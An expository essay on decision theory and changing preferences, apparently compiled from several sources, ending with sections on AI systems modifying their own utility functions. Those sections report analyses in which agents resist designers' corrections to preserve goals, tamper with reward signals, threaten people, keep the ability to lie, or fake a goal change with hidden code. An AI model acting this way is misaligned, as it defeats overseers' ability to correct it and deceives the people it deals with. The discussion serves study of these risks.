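Such a decision-maker may pay to avoid information. For example, someone using a coin that has already landed must decide which side stands for Bill before learning the result, or the chances won't be fair. Refusing free information is usually a sign of irrationality, but Bradley and Stefánsson answer that here it follows from wanting the chances to be fair, so it cannot be an independent objection to that preference.

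### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act so as to earn as much reward as possible, usually avoids these costs by using a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. Its total over time is still a utility function over histories, but a very restricted one. The proof by Abel and colleagues that such functions cannot express every task covers three kinds of task that a designer might want an agent to perform:

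- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies, which says that some are better than others but need not rank every pair
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A reward function expresses a task in a given environment if the total rewards it assigns, with later rewards counting for less, satisfy all of these requirements.

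One task that no Markov reward function can express is to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, pressing a red or a blue button in each, and moves to the other room whichever button it presses. The acceptable policies are "red on the left, blue on the right" and the reverse. Each policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its rewards in the two rooms, with fixed weights. The totals for the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for "always red" and "always blue". If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well.

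A reward that depends on the previous action solves the problem. If the agent earns 1 whenever it presses a different button from last time, both acceptable policies earn the maximum and the other two earn nothing. This reward becomes Markov if we include the last button in the current state. The tasks a Markov reward can express therefore depend on how much of the past the state description includes.

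Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards because they are standard in reinforcement learning and represent the immediate worth of a situation intuitively, and because rewards based on whole histories may become too hard to learn as histories get longer. They found an efficient way to test whether a suitable Markov reward exists. How often a policy leads to each state and action does not depend on the rewards, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm can find a solution or show that there is none.

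They applied this test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer also needs to know where the agent will act, because some tasks can be expressed in each of two environments separately but not by one reward function for both.

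*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks in three other classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks where attitudes to risk matter, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. It also describes a result that adds two axioms and an assumption to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Together, these are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to express a task, provided that the discount on later rewards can vary between transitions.

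Even a utility function over complete histories cannot capture preferences about what would have happened. Perea points out in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* that a player may care about actions that nobody took. Suppose the mother would have given her daughter the treat even if her son had won the toss. If the daughter wins, the events are the same as after an honest toss, so a utility function over events must value the two cases equally. To distinguish them, utility would have to depend on the mother's whole plan. The recursion could not then evaluate each branch separately, because the value of her action after one result would depend on what she would have done after the other.

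## Preferences that change with experience

The mother with one treat has the same utility function before and after the toss, even though the result affects what she wants to do. But people also change what they value. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer working as a tax accountant. When preferences change in this way, an agent's utility function depends on what has happened to the agent so far, and the agent may rank the same two histories differently at different times. Under expected-utility theory, an agent should maximise its own utility function, but the theory doesn't specify which one if the agent has had several or expects to acquire another.

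Preferences often change with experience. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites studies that followed people through adulthood and found that they tend to gain self-control and think further ahead. Acting on a preference can also change it, most often when the preference is weak or uncertain.

### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Preferences can change because time passes. Suppose an agent values today's rewards in full but halves the value of all later rewards, however long the wait. It can choose 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 on day 11.

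| | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 1 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait for the 15 |
| On day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

The agent plans to wait, then changes its mind on day 10 without learning anything new. It compares the same two histories both times, so no single utility function over histories can represent both preferences.

Economists call this *present bias* and often model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At time t, the agent maximises

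uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where uₜ is the utility it gets at time t, δ reduces the value of a reward for each period of delay, and β reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. The agent above has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. If β = 1, plans don't reverse. With δ = 0.9, for instance, 15 on day 11 is worth 1.35 times as much as 10 on day 10, whether the agent compares them on day 1 or day 10.

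Even an agent with β = 1 may not have one utility function over complete histories. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that a person's selves at different times can agree about entire histories only if the person values past consumption more than present consumption, and more the further back it lies. Suppose an agent halves the value of a reward for each day of delay. On day 3, it agrees with its earlier selves only if it values a reward from day 2 twice as much as one from day 3, and a reward from day 1 four times as much. If it doesn't, the disagreement has no effect on what the agent does, because it can't change past rewards.

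### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz asked how people with such preferences should plan. He observed that some don't notice the problem, while others commit themselves in advance or make only plans they will carry out. Hammond compared "naive" and "sophisticated" choosers in 1976, and McClennen later defended "resolute" choosers.

Suppose the agent can pay on day 1 to lock in the later reward, which reduces it from 15 to 14.

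| Chooser | What it does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Expects to wait, so doesn't pay for the lock, then changes its mind | 10 on day 10 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would take the 10, worth 5 on day 1, so pays for the lock, worth 7 | 14 on day 11 |
| Resolute | Plans to wait, doesn't pay for the lock and keeps to its plan | 15 on day 11 |

Naivety can be a matter of degree. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models agents who don't know in advance how patient they will be. If they overestimate their future patience, the reversal becomes stronger.

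The resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by the standards of either day, since 15 on day 11 is always preferable to 14 on day 11. But on day 10 it has to turn down a reward worth 10 for one it now values at 7.5, so it maximises the utility function it had on day 1 rather than the one it has when it chooses.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who would like to spend five minutes on social media. They would rather stay off it than spend thirty, but they know that once they log on they will want to stay for thirty. A sophisticated chooser doesn't log on unless an app can cut them off after five minutes, while a resolute chooser logs on and leaves on time. Pettigrew objects that resolute choice demands too much, because someone who had once made the best plan for their whole life, judged by their values at the time, could never rationally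 form new values and act on them.

A mentalist can also deny that temptation changes preferences. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) suggests that tempted people keep their values while a craving or a fear stops them from acting on them. It notes that economists often treat temptation as a brief change in what someone wants, but then the tempted person would just do what they most wanted, and it would be hard to explain why they feel torn. On Pettigrew's view, an agent that gives in to temptation and takes the 10 is failing to maximise the utility function it already had. A behaviourist cannot distinguish this failure from a change of utility function by the choice alone.

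### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose someone pays £5 to exchange an opera ticket for a football ticket, then comes to prefer opera and pays another £5 to swap back. Like the academic who bribed the dean, they end up with what they started with and less money. The academic's preferences formed a cycle at a single moment, but this person's are consistent both before and after the change, so the loss doesn't show that they were ever irrational.

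The person may still have made a mistake. If they knew their taste would change before either event, they paid for a football ticket they could expect to give up. Even by the preferences they had at the time, keeping the opera ticket was better than ending up with it and £10 less. If they could not have known, we can only say they were unlucky.

Foresight does not always prevent a loss. The sophisticated chooser knows exactly what will happen on day 10 and still ends up with 14 when it could have had 15. Two business partners who don't trust each other are in a similar position when they pay a lawyer to write a contract. Both would be better off keeping their word without one, but neither is irrational for wanting it.

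Some economists model a single person as a series of successive selves. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats present bias as a game between these selves, in which a sophisticated person correctly predicts what the later ones will do. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) explains one reason for such models. A later self can revise any plan, so there may be little point in supposing that an earlier self chooses the later actions, and we can treat each self as an agent that acts only once.

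Pettigrew also denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. This seems right when a person's values have really changed and each self has a reasonable claim to act on its own values. It is less convincing when a person switches back and forth every week and pays each time, because every self is then worse off than if they had all agreed to keep either ticket.

### Whether basic tastes ever change

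A person's preferences can change while their utility function stays the same. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer one of them after learning that it has won. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a change in a *derived* preference, because the person wanted a winning ticket all along. A *fundamental* preference is one that no other preference justifies or explains.

In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that fundamental preferences never change and are the same for everyone. They attributed changes in behaviour to changes in people's information, skills or circumstances. People who listen to a lot of music, for example, get better at appreciating it and so listen to more.

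Stigler and Becker applied the same reasoning to heroin. They supposed that people want euphoria, and that using heroin produces it but makes it harder to produce later. If people want roughly the same amount of euphoria even as it becomes harder to produce, they will use more and more heroin, although their basic tastes stay the same. This amounts to a fixed utility function over histories, much like the one for getting used to consumption. For fashion, they suggested that people want social distinction. Shoulder pads provided it in the 1980s but not later.

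Strohmaier and Messerli reply that such a model isn't true just because it can be constructed. Heroin alters the brain, and if preferences are mental states that depend on the brain, it would be surprising if heroin changed none of the fundamental ones. Growing up or being pregnant may have the same effect. Information can also change people without giving them a reason to change. A sociable person who learns that someone they love has died may lose interest in parties, but the news doesn't show that parties are a worse way of getting something they always wanted.

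Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that assuming stable tastes makes explanations simpler. We then have to introduce euphoria to explain heroin use and social distinction to explain fashion, along with assumptions about how people produce each of them. Dietrich and List similarly argue that to explain every change in preference by new information, we would have to give people implausibly complicated beliefs and preferences about a much finer set of outcomes.

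The argument about the brain will not persuade a behaviourist, who can treat a stable function and a changing one as two ways of describing the same choices. But present bias is hard to explain by new information on any reading, because the agent learns nothing between day 1 and day 10. Strohmaier and Messerli still recommend looking for explanations like Stigler and Becker's first, because it is too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by supposing that preferences changed.

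### When the choice determines the preferences

The problem is harder when an agent's choice affects which utility function it ends up with. Suppose someone is deciding between teaching and nursing, and knows that either career will affect how she values both.

| | Value of teaching | Value of nursing |
|---|---|---|
| **Each career wins her over** | | |
| After becoming a teacher | 8 | 4 |
| After becoming a nurse | 4 | 8 |
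| **Each career puts her off** | | |
| After becoming a teacher | 4 | 8 |
| After becoming a nurse | 8 | 4 |

If each career wins her over, she would prefer teaching as a teacher and nursing as a nurse. If each career puts her off, she would prefer nursing as a teacher and teaching as a nurse. She cannot decide in either case by consulting her future utility function, because which function she will have depends on which career she chooses. A rule of picking whatever she would later prefer would permit both careers in the first case and neither in the second. Pettigrew, following Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, calls the first kind of choice *self-reinforcing* and the second *self-frustrating*.

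In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses a self-frustrating choice, in which you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. He argues that in judging a life, you should ignore what you would have thought of it if you had lived differently. In our table, this leaves only the value each career would have for her if she took it up. These values are equal, so her future preferences give her no reason to choose one career over the other.

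They need not be equal. Suppose teaching would leave her valuing teaching at 8 and nursing at 9, while nursing would leave her valuing teaching at 4 and nursing at 2. Whichever career she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. But she will be much happier with teaching than nursing, and on Bykvist's view her regret doesn't count. This seems sensible, provided we can compare her 8 as a teacher with her 2 as a nurse.

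### Transformative experience

The career table assumes that she knows in advance how each career would change her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that we cannot know this for some of our most important choices. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) explains that Paul's argument involves two kinds of change. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this any other way, as when you first taste durian. It is *personally* transformative if it changes something central to who you are, such as your values. Becoming a parent can be both. If you can't know what parenthood would be like, you apparently can't assign it a utility, and if it would change your values, you don't know which self's utility to use.

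Pettigrew responds to the epistemic problem by treating your own future utilities as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose that after talking to parents and reading surveys you think there is a 60% chance you would value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance you would value it at 1. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 6.4, so you should prefer it to a childless life worth 5. According to *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, Paul holds that modifying decision theory in this way makes people choose in a way that conflicts with their authenticity, because they would be basing one of the most personal decisions of their lives on what happened to other people.

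Paul's argument also seems to prove too much. Few of us know what it is like to lose a leg to a shark, but avoiding that is obviously rational. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024) suggests that a transformative choice challenges rational decision-making only if it could satisfy some of the core preferences we would then have and frustrate others. It adds that we can partly imagine what traumatic experiences are like.

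Another reply is that the problem arises only on some readings of decision theory. As Randell explains, the problem requires that utilities are more fundamental than preferences and that people deliberate by working out expected utilities. A constructivist rejects the first assumption. If you prefer adopting a child to remaining childless, your utilities just summarise that preference, which already reflects how much you care about your future values. You can also reject the second assumption by using the theory only to assess choices, since people then don't have to calculate anything beforehand.

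Pettigrew accepts that changing values would pose no special problem for a constructivist. He is a realist because he wants a theory that people can use when they deliberate. Constructivism avoids the contradiction, but it offers little help to someone who, like the person Paul is writing about, hasn't yet decided whether to prefer adoption.

### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew first considers the view that our values never really change. Suppose you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If someone asks you on Monday what to deliver on Friday, you should ask for the chocolate, because you want all along to enjoy your ice cream. But it is difficult to say what someone wants all along when they choose a career. The best candidate is getting whatever they value at the time, which means judging each moment by the values they have then.

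This view gives the wrong answer for a novelist who wants above all to have finished a novel but will stop caring once she has. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, yet it isn't irrational for her to write the book. The view also implies that people should abandon their current values whenever they could acquire others that are easier to satisfy.

Another solution, close to one Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is to consult your preferences about your preferences. You might prefer not to have children but wish you were someone who wanted them. Pettigrew points out that these second-order preferences often change along with the others. Even when they don't, he sees no reason for them to take priority, since you could remove the conflict by giving up the wish instead of changing the first preference. In a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may feel this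 idea deserves more than three pages.

The last solution, which Wedgwood defends in some form, is that our values are beliefs about what is objectively good. We do not usually ask whether to act on our past, present or future beliefs, because our current beliefs should already take account of what we expect to learn. If you are certain that tomorrow you will think, with good reason, that rain on Saturday is 70% likely, you should think so today. But people can foresee a change in their values without expecting to learn anything. Pettigrew also finds it implausible that there is one correct utility function for everyone.

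### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of all of them. When you decide for a group, the other members can't object if you rely on your own well-informed beliefs, because everyone wants the truth. But they can object if you consider only your own values. He therefore uses the present self's probabilities and a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. The utility of an outcome o is

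U(o) = α₁U₁(o) + α₂U₂(o) + … + αₙUₙ(o),

where Uᵢ is the utility function the person has at time i if o comes about, and the weights αᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value of U.

His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values a police career at 3 and conservation at 5. Her values will stay the same if she goes into conservation, but if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and her utility for being a police officer will rise to 10. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, the police career is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation is worth 5 for any α.

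| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 5 | Police |

The calculation leaves out what Aneri would think of conservation after joining the police, which agrees with Bykvist's view that lives one doesn't lead are irrelevant. It does include what she thinks now, which explains why "I'll be glad I did it" is not a good enough reason to act. Pettigrew describes a woman with a virus who wants a child. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there will be no such risk if she waits three months. Whether or not she waits, she will love the child she has and be equally glad of her choice, so her present preference for a child without the disease decides the matter.

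The average depends on describing outcomes in enough detail. Pettigrew accepts that coarser and finer descriptions can lead to different advice, and recommends a description that specifies everything any of the selves will ever care about. As with Maurice's holidays, we have to know what matters to someone before we can apply the theory, but here that includes what will matter to their future selves.

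### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

The proposal adds up the utilities of different selves, so it needs a common scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide one, because it leaves the zero and unit of each self's utility function arbitrary. In Aneri's case, changing either can change what she should do, even though her future self's preferences stay the same. With a weight of 0.8 on her present self, she should choose conservation. But if we double all her future police self's utilities, the 10 becomes 20, the police career is worth 6.4 and she should join the police. With a weight of 0.6, she should join the police. But if we subtract 5 from all her future police self's utilities, the 10 becomes 5, the police career is worth only 3.8 and she should choose conservation.

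Pettigrew considers several ways to fix the scale. John Harsanyi suggested imagining yourself in other people's positions and comparing them, but Paul denies that we can do this for the self we would be after a transformative experience. Giving everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1 would let someone raise the utility of their lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse torture. We also can't fix the scale by finding outcomes that both selves value equally, because every complete outcome specifies Aneri's career, so the value of all of them changes when she changes her mind about careers.

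Pettigrew therefore proposes comparing differences. Aneri might judge that the value of a particular life in the police has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between that life and another one. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them. This is more plausible for someone looking back on a change than for someone who has to choose before it happens.

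Randell objects to measuring the utilities with gambles, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method assumes that risk has no value of its own. But climbers value mountaineering partly because it involves facing danger, and a safe version would be a different experience. Randell argues that many transformative choices are like this. A new teacher, for example, risks becoming cynical about students, and can take pride in having avoided it. The method then mismeasures the value of the experience, because it treats the risk as separate from it.

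### Who sets the weights

Aneri's choice depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly constrains them. Giving all selves equal weight can have terrible results, even though it might seem fair. Suppose an activist values her oppressive society at 2. She could reform it into one she values at 4, or get used to the oppression and come to value it at 9. If her past, present and future selves count equally, accepting the oppression is worth (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, which is more than the 4 she would get from reform.

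Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one. He adapts this idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is how much a person's later selves share with them, including memories and beliefs. For Pettigrew, shared values count too, so the activist can give little weight to a self who accepts oppression. Past selves may also deserve some weight, especially if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Other philosophers, such as Richard Brandt, thought it strange to base a decision on what you wanted ten years ago.

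Burri (2022), in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that such considerations provide little guidance. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because his retired self will have values so different from his present ones.

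Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying portraits. Burri replies that one could reasonably argue that her later values are morally better and so deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since people can consider other factors when they set the weights. But it then permits Fernanda to choose either option, so it doesn't help her decide.

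The weights cannot justify every choice. If Aneri valued a police career at 3 now and would value it at no more than 4 later, no weighted average could reach the 5 she gets from conservation. The theory rules out options that are worse from every self's point of view, if we can compare the selves' utilities. When the selves disagree, as they do in all difficult cases, the answer depends on the weight each one gets. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also treats conflicts between a present-biased person's selves as a problem of aggregating preferences, and it too needs further assumptions, in this case about how each self ranks complete histories. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book, because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

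## Choosing a utility function with the one you already have

Aneri's values would change as a side effect of her career. A program that can rewrite its own code might be able to choose a new utility function directly, and which one it should choose depends on the function it uses to score the candidates.

Suppose a chess program's utility function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a draw or loss. The program can keep this function or adopt one of two others, either of which would change how it plays.

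| Function the program adopts | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score by the new function | Score by the current function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wins are worth 1 (current) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wins and draws are worth 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Every result is worth 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.05 |

If the program judges its choice of utility function by the new function, it should choose one that assigns every result the maximum value of 1. No other choice can score higher, however badly the program then plays. If it judges the choice by its current function, it should keep that function.

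Scoring by the new function also requires a common scale, since otherwise 0.9 by one function cannot count as more than 0.6 by another. Without an upper limit on utilities, there would be no best choice, because a function that gives everything 11 scores higher than one that gives everything 10, and so on without end.

A program needs no extra decision rule to choose a new utility function using its current one. Adopting a function is an action like any other, and the program evaluates it by its consequences. In 2008 Omohundro argued on these grounds that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self shares them.

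### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step in its model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the value of each later step. The paper defines three kinds of agent.

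- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts its own actions as if it will keep its current policy whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its current function and predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose the chess program plays one game per step and γ is 0.9. Winning 60% of its games forever is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. The table compares this with adopting the function that values every result at 1. The new function takes effect after the current game.

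| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to always choose the utility function that gives 1 to everything, because this earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. They also prove that, for an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value. An ignorant agent therefore has no incentive to modify itself, but it may do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

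The theorem about realistic agents is that if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The proof goes step by step. If the agent's current policy is still optimal by the original function, the agent will not adopt a successor that would act worse after some observation, because the model gives every observation a nonzero probability and the change would therefore lower the expected value. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

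The result assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, that nobody else can change its utility function, and that neither its observations nor its utility depend on how it has modified itself. Because the utility function has no penalty for modification itself, the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The model also lets the agent make any change at any time, which real agents cannot do, but an agent that avoids harmful changes under these conditions will also avoid them when it has fewer options.

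Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. This is desirable only if the original function is right, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time may change itself so that it stops learning. A chess program that values the reward signal it receives could still tamper with the signal, because that doesn't require changing its utility function.

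Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result for agents that choose both an action and their next policy. He assumed a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to choose a better combination of action and next policy in some later situation. But the agent's current policy already chooses the best combination in every situation, so no strictly better policy exists.

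Hibbard's agent keeps its policy whenever another policy ties with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result therefore shows only that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and even ignorant agents have such a policy. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

Hibbard does not think agents should protect their beliefs in the same way. An agent cannot use its present predictions to discover that other predictions would be more accurate, but it can learn better ones from its past observations. Those observations cannot show a utility function to be inaccurate in this way.

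We can also describe the hedonistic agent as having one fixed aim, to receive high scores from whatever function it has, even though it seems to let its future function decide. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this view of a related case, in which an AI system tampers with the memory unit that records its progress towards a goal. They conclude that people were wrong about the system's goal, which was always to maximise the recorded number.

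### When others respond to what an agent values

Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Neither assumption holds if other agents can see what the agent values and treat it accordingly. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI system might then change its utility function because doing so serves the function it already has. They list three conditions that should account for most such cases: the system expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

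In one example, a system promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Helping raises the system's utility by 10 and lowers hers by 1, while giving the reward lowers the system's utility by 3 and raises hers by 3. Once she has helped, the system has no reason to give her the reward. It could change this by visibly adding to its utility function a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
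|---|---|---|
| System's utility if Alice helps and it pays | 7 | 7 |
| System's utility if Alice helps and it doesn't pay | 10 | 5 |
| What Alice can expect from helping | −1 | 2 |
| What Alice does | Refuses | Helps |
| Result by the system's original function | 0 | 7 |

A threat works in the same way. If the system visibly gives itself a reason to punish Alice for refusing, she may help in order to avoid punishment, and the system gets 10 without paying or punishing her. The system resembles the sophisticated chooser who pays to lock in a later reward, except that it restricts its future choices by changing its own utility function.

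An agent can also gain in bargaining by changing its utility function. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, and the other knows this, the other does best to accept $20. But if both have made the same change, they get nothing.

An agent may also do better if it remains able to lie. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the fields if they don't know. Suppose the system loses 0, 10 and 2 units of utility in these cases. If the system cannot lie, it will announce that a strong castle is strong, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence, and the expected loss is 5. If everyone knows the system can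 lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements, and the loss is always 2.

An agent could also discourage blackmail by making itself hate giving in to it. But it is hard to define blackmail without including, for example, a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

Each change to an agent's utility function can be an improvement according to the function it has at the time, yet still lead to disaster according to the original one. Miller and colleagues describe a system that wants only paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, both adopt a function that gives paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. A powerful third system that hates paperclips then threatens war unless the two allies come to hate paperclips too.

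| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the alliance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Join the alliance | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Later, fight the third system | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Later, give in to it | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The system joins the alliance because it expects 12 paperclips instead of 10. It then gives in because its new function values the result at 10 instead of 6. It ends up with no paperclips and a utility function that counts them as bad, though they were the only thing it originally valued.

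The system could have prevented this by including in its new utility function a large penalty for any later change that would be worse under the original function. It could also have pretended to change, or hidden code that would later restore its old goal. Potential allies know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect systems that want to be trusted to make their utility functions easy for others to check.

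### Wanting to want something else

People sometimes wish they had different desires, even when nobody else will respond to the change. Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account in 1971. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's *will* is whichever desire produces action, and a *second-order volition* is wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

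Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and has a second-order volition for the desire to abstain to win. The willing addict wants the desire for the drug to win. The *wanton* doesn't care which desire wins. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if a willing addict's craving stopped being effective, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. Omohundro similarly argues that agents protect their goals, but the willing addict protects a desire because of a second-order desire about it.

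If someone offered the three addicts a cure, the unwilling addict's second-order volition would favour taking it, the willing addict's would favour refusing it, and the wanton would have no view about which desire to keep. But the unwilling addict's second-order volition does not control what the addict does now, so it may not control the decision about the cure either. Frankfurt's account is about whose will is free, and does not provide a utility function that weighs the craving against the wish to be rid of it.

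Jeffrey's theory can do this with a single function, because agents assign desirabilities to propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition. In 1974 Jeffrey discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Suppose the smoker's present desirabilities are as follows.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking | 5 | 3 |
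| Prefers abstaining | 1 | 8 |

The smoker knows that they prefer smoking, so they compare 5 with 3 and light a cigarette. Now suppose a pill would make them prefer abstaining, after which they would abstain with probability 0.9. Taking it is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, which is more than 5, so they should take it. The smoker uses their current utility function for both choices, so the choices are consistent. They want to change because that function depends on what they prefer. Omohundro allowed for this exception to his argument when he noted that a system may value having a utility function of a particular form.

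Sen proposed in the 1970s that people can rank entire rankings. One ranking might represent a person's own welfare, another their interests leaving out sympathy for others, and a third the choices they actually make. A "meta-ranking" could order these and other possible rankings by how moral they are.

Sen applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people each get 3 if both keep an agreement and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. If each ranks the outcomes by their own payoff, both break the agreement and get 2. If they acted on rankings that put mutual cooperation first, and trusted each other to do so, they would each get 3. Their original rankings would favour this change, much as the AI system's original function favours becoming trustworthy to Alice. But a meta-ranking could place the more cooperative ranking higher on moral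 grounds alone, and people may still act on a ranking they place lower.

*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should collect evidence about second-order preferences, because it shows what people identify with and who they wish to become. They could use this evidence to refine their judgements about what makes people better off. But Pettigrew's objection to giving these preferences priority still applies.

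### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the "worldview" from which they will judge their experiences. In choosing, a person gives some weight to the current worldview and some to the one they would adopt. If λ is the weight on the current worldview, adopting a new one is worth

(1 − λ) × the new worldview's utility + λ × the current worldview's utility

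in each period, where both utilities are for the action the person would choose under the new worldview. People with a lower λ have more "mindset flexibility".

For example, an ambitious lawyer values long hours at 6 and short hours at 2. If she became contented, she would value long hours at 3 and short hours at 9, so she would work short hours.

| Weight on current worldview (λ) | Stay ambitious | Become contented |
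|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

The agent scores with only the new function if λ is 0, as a hedonistic agent does, and with only the current one if λ is 1, as a realistic agent does. The lawyer becomes contented if λ is below 3/7. *The view from manywhere* defends a similar compromise for someone deciding whether to order a dessert. It recommends a kind of bargain between the present self and the self the person imagines being that afternoon, rather than relying on the judgement of the moment or on an idealised, "enlightened" judgement.

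Bernheim and colleagues also allow people to adopt mixtures of worldviews. This makes no difference in the lawyer's case, because a pure worldview is always best for her. But suppose contentment also made long hours more pleasant, so that she would value them at 7. With λ at 0.8, becoming contented at once is worth only 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so she stays as she is, which is worth 6. With a mixture of one third ambition and two thirds contentment, she would value both long and short hours at about 6.7. If she would still work long hours, adopting the mixture is worth 0.2 × 6.7 + 0.8 × 6, or about 6.1, slightly more than staying as she is.

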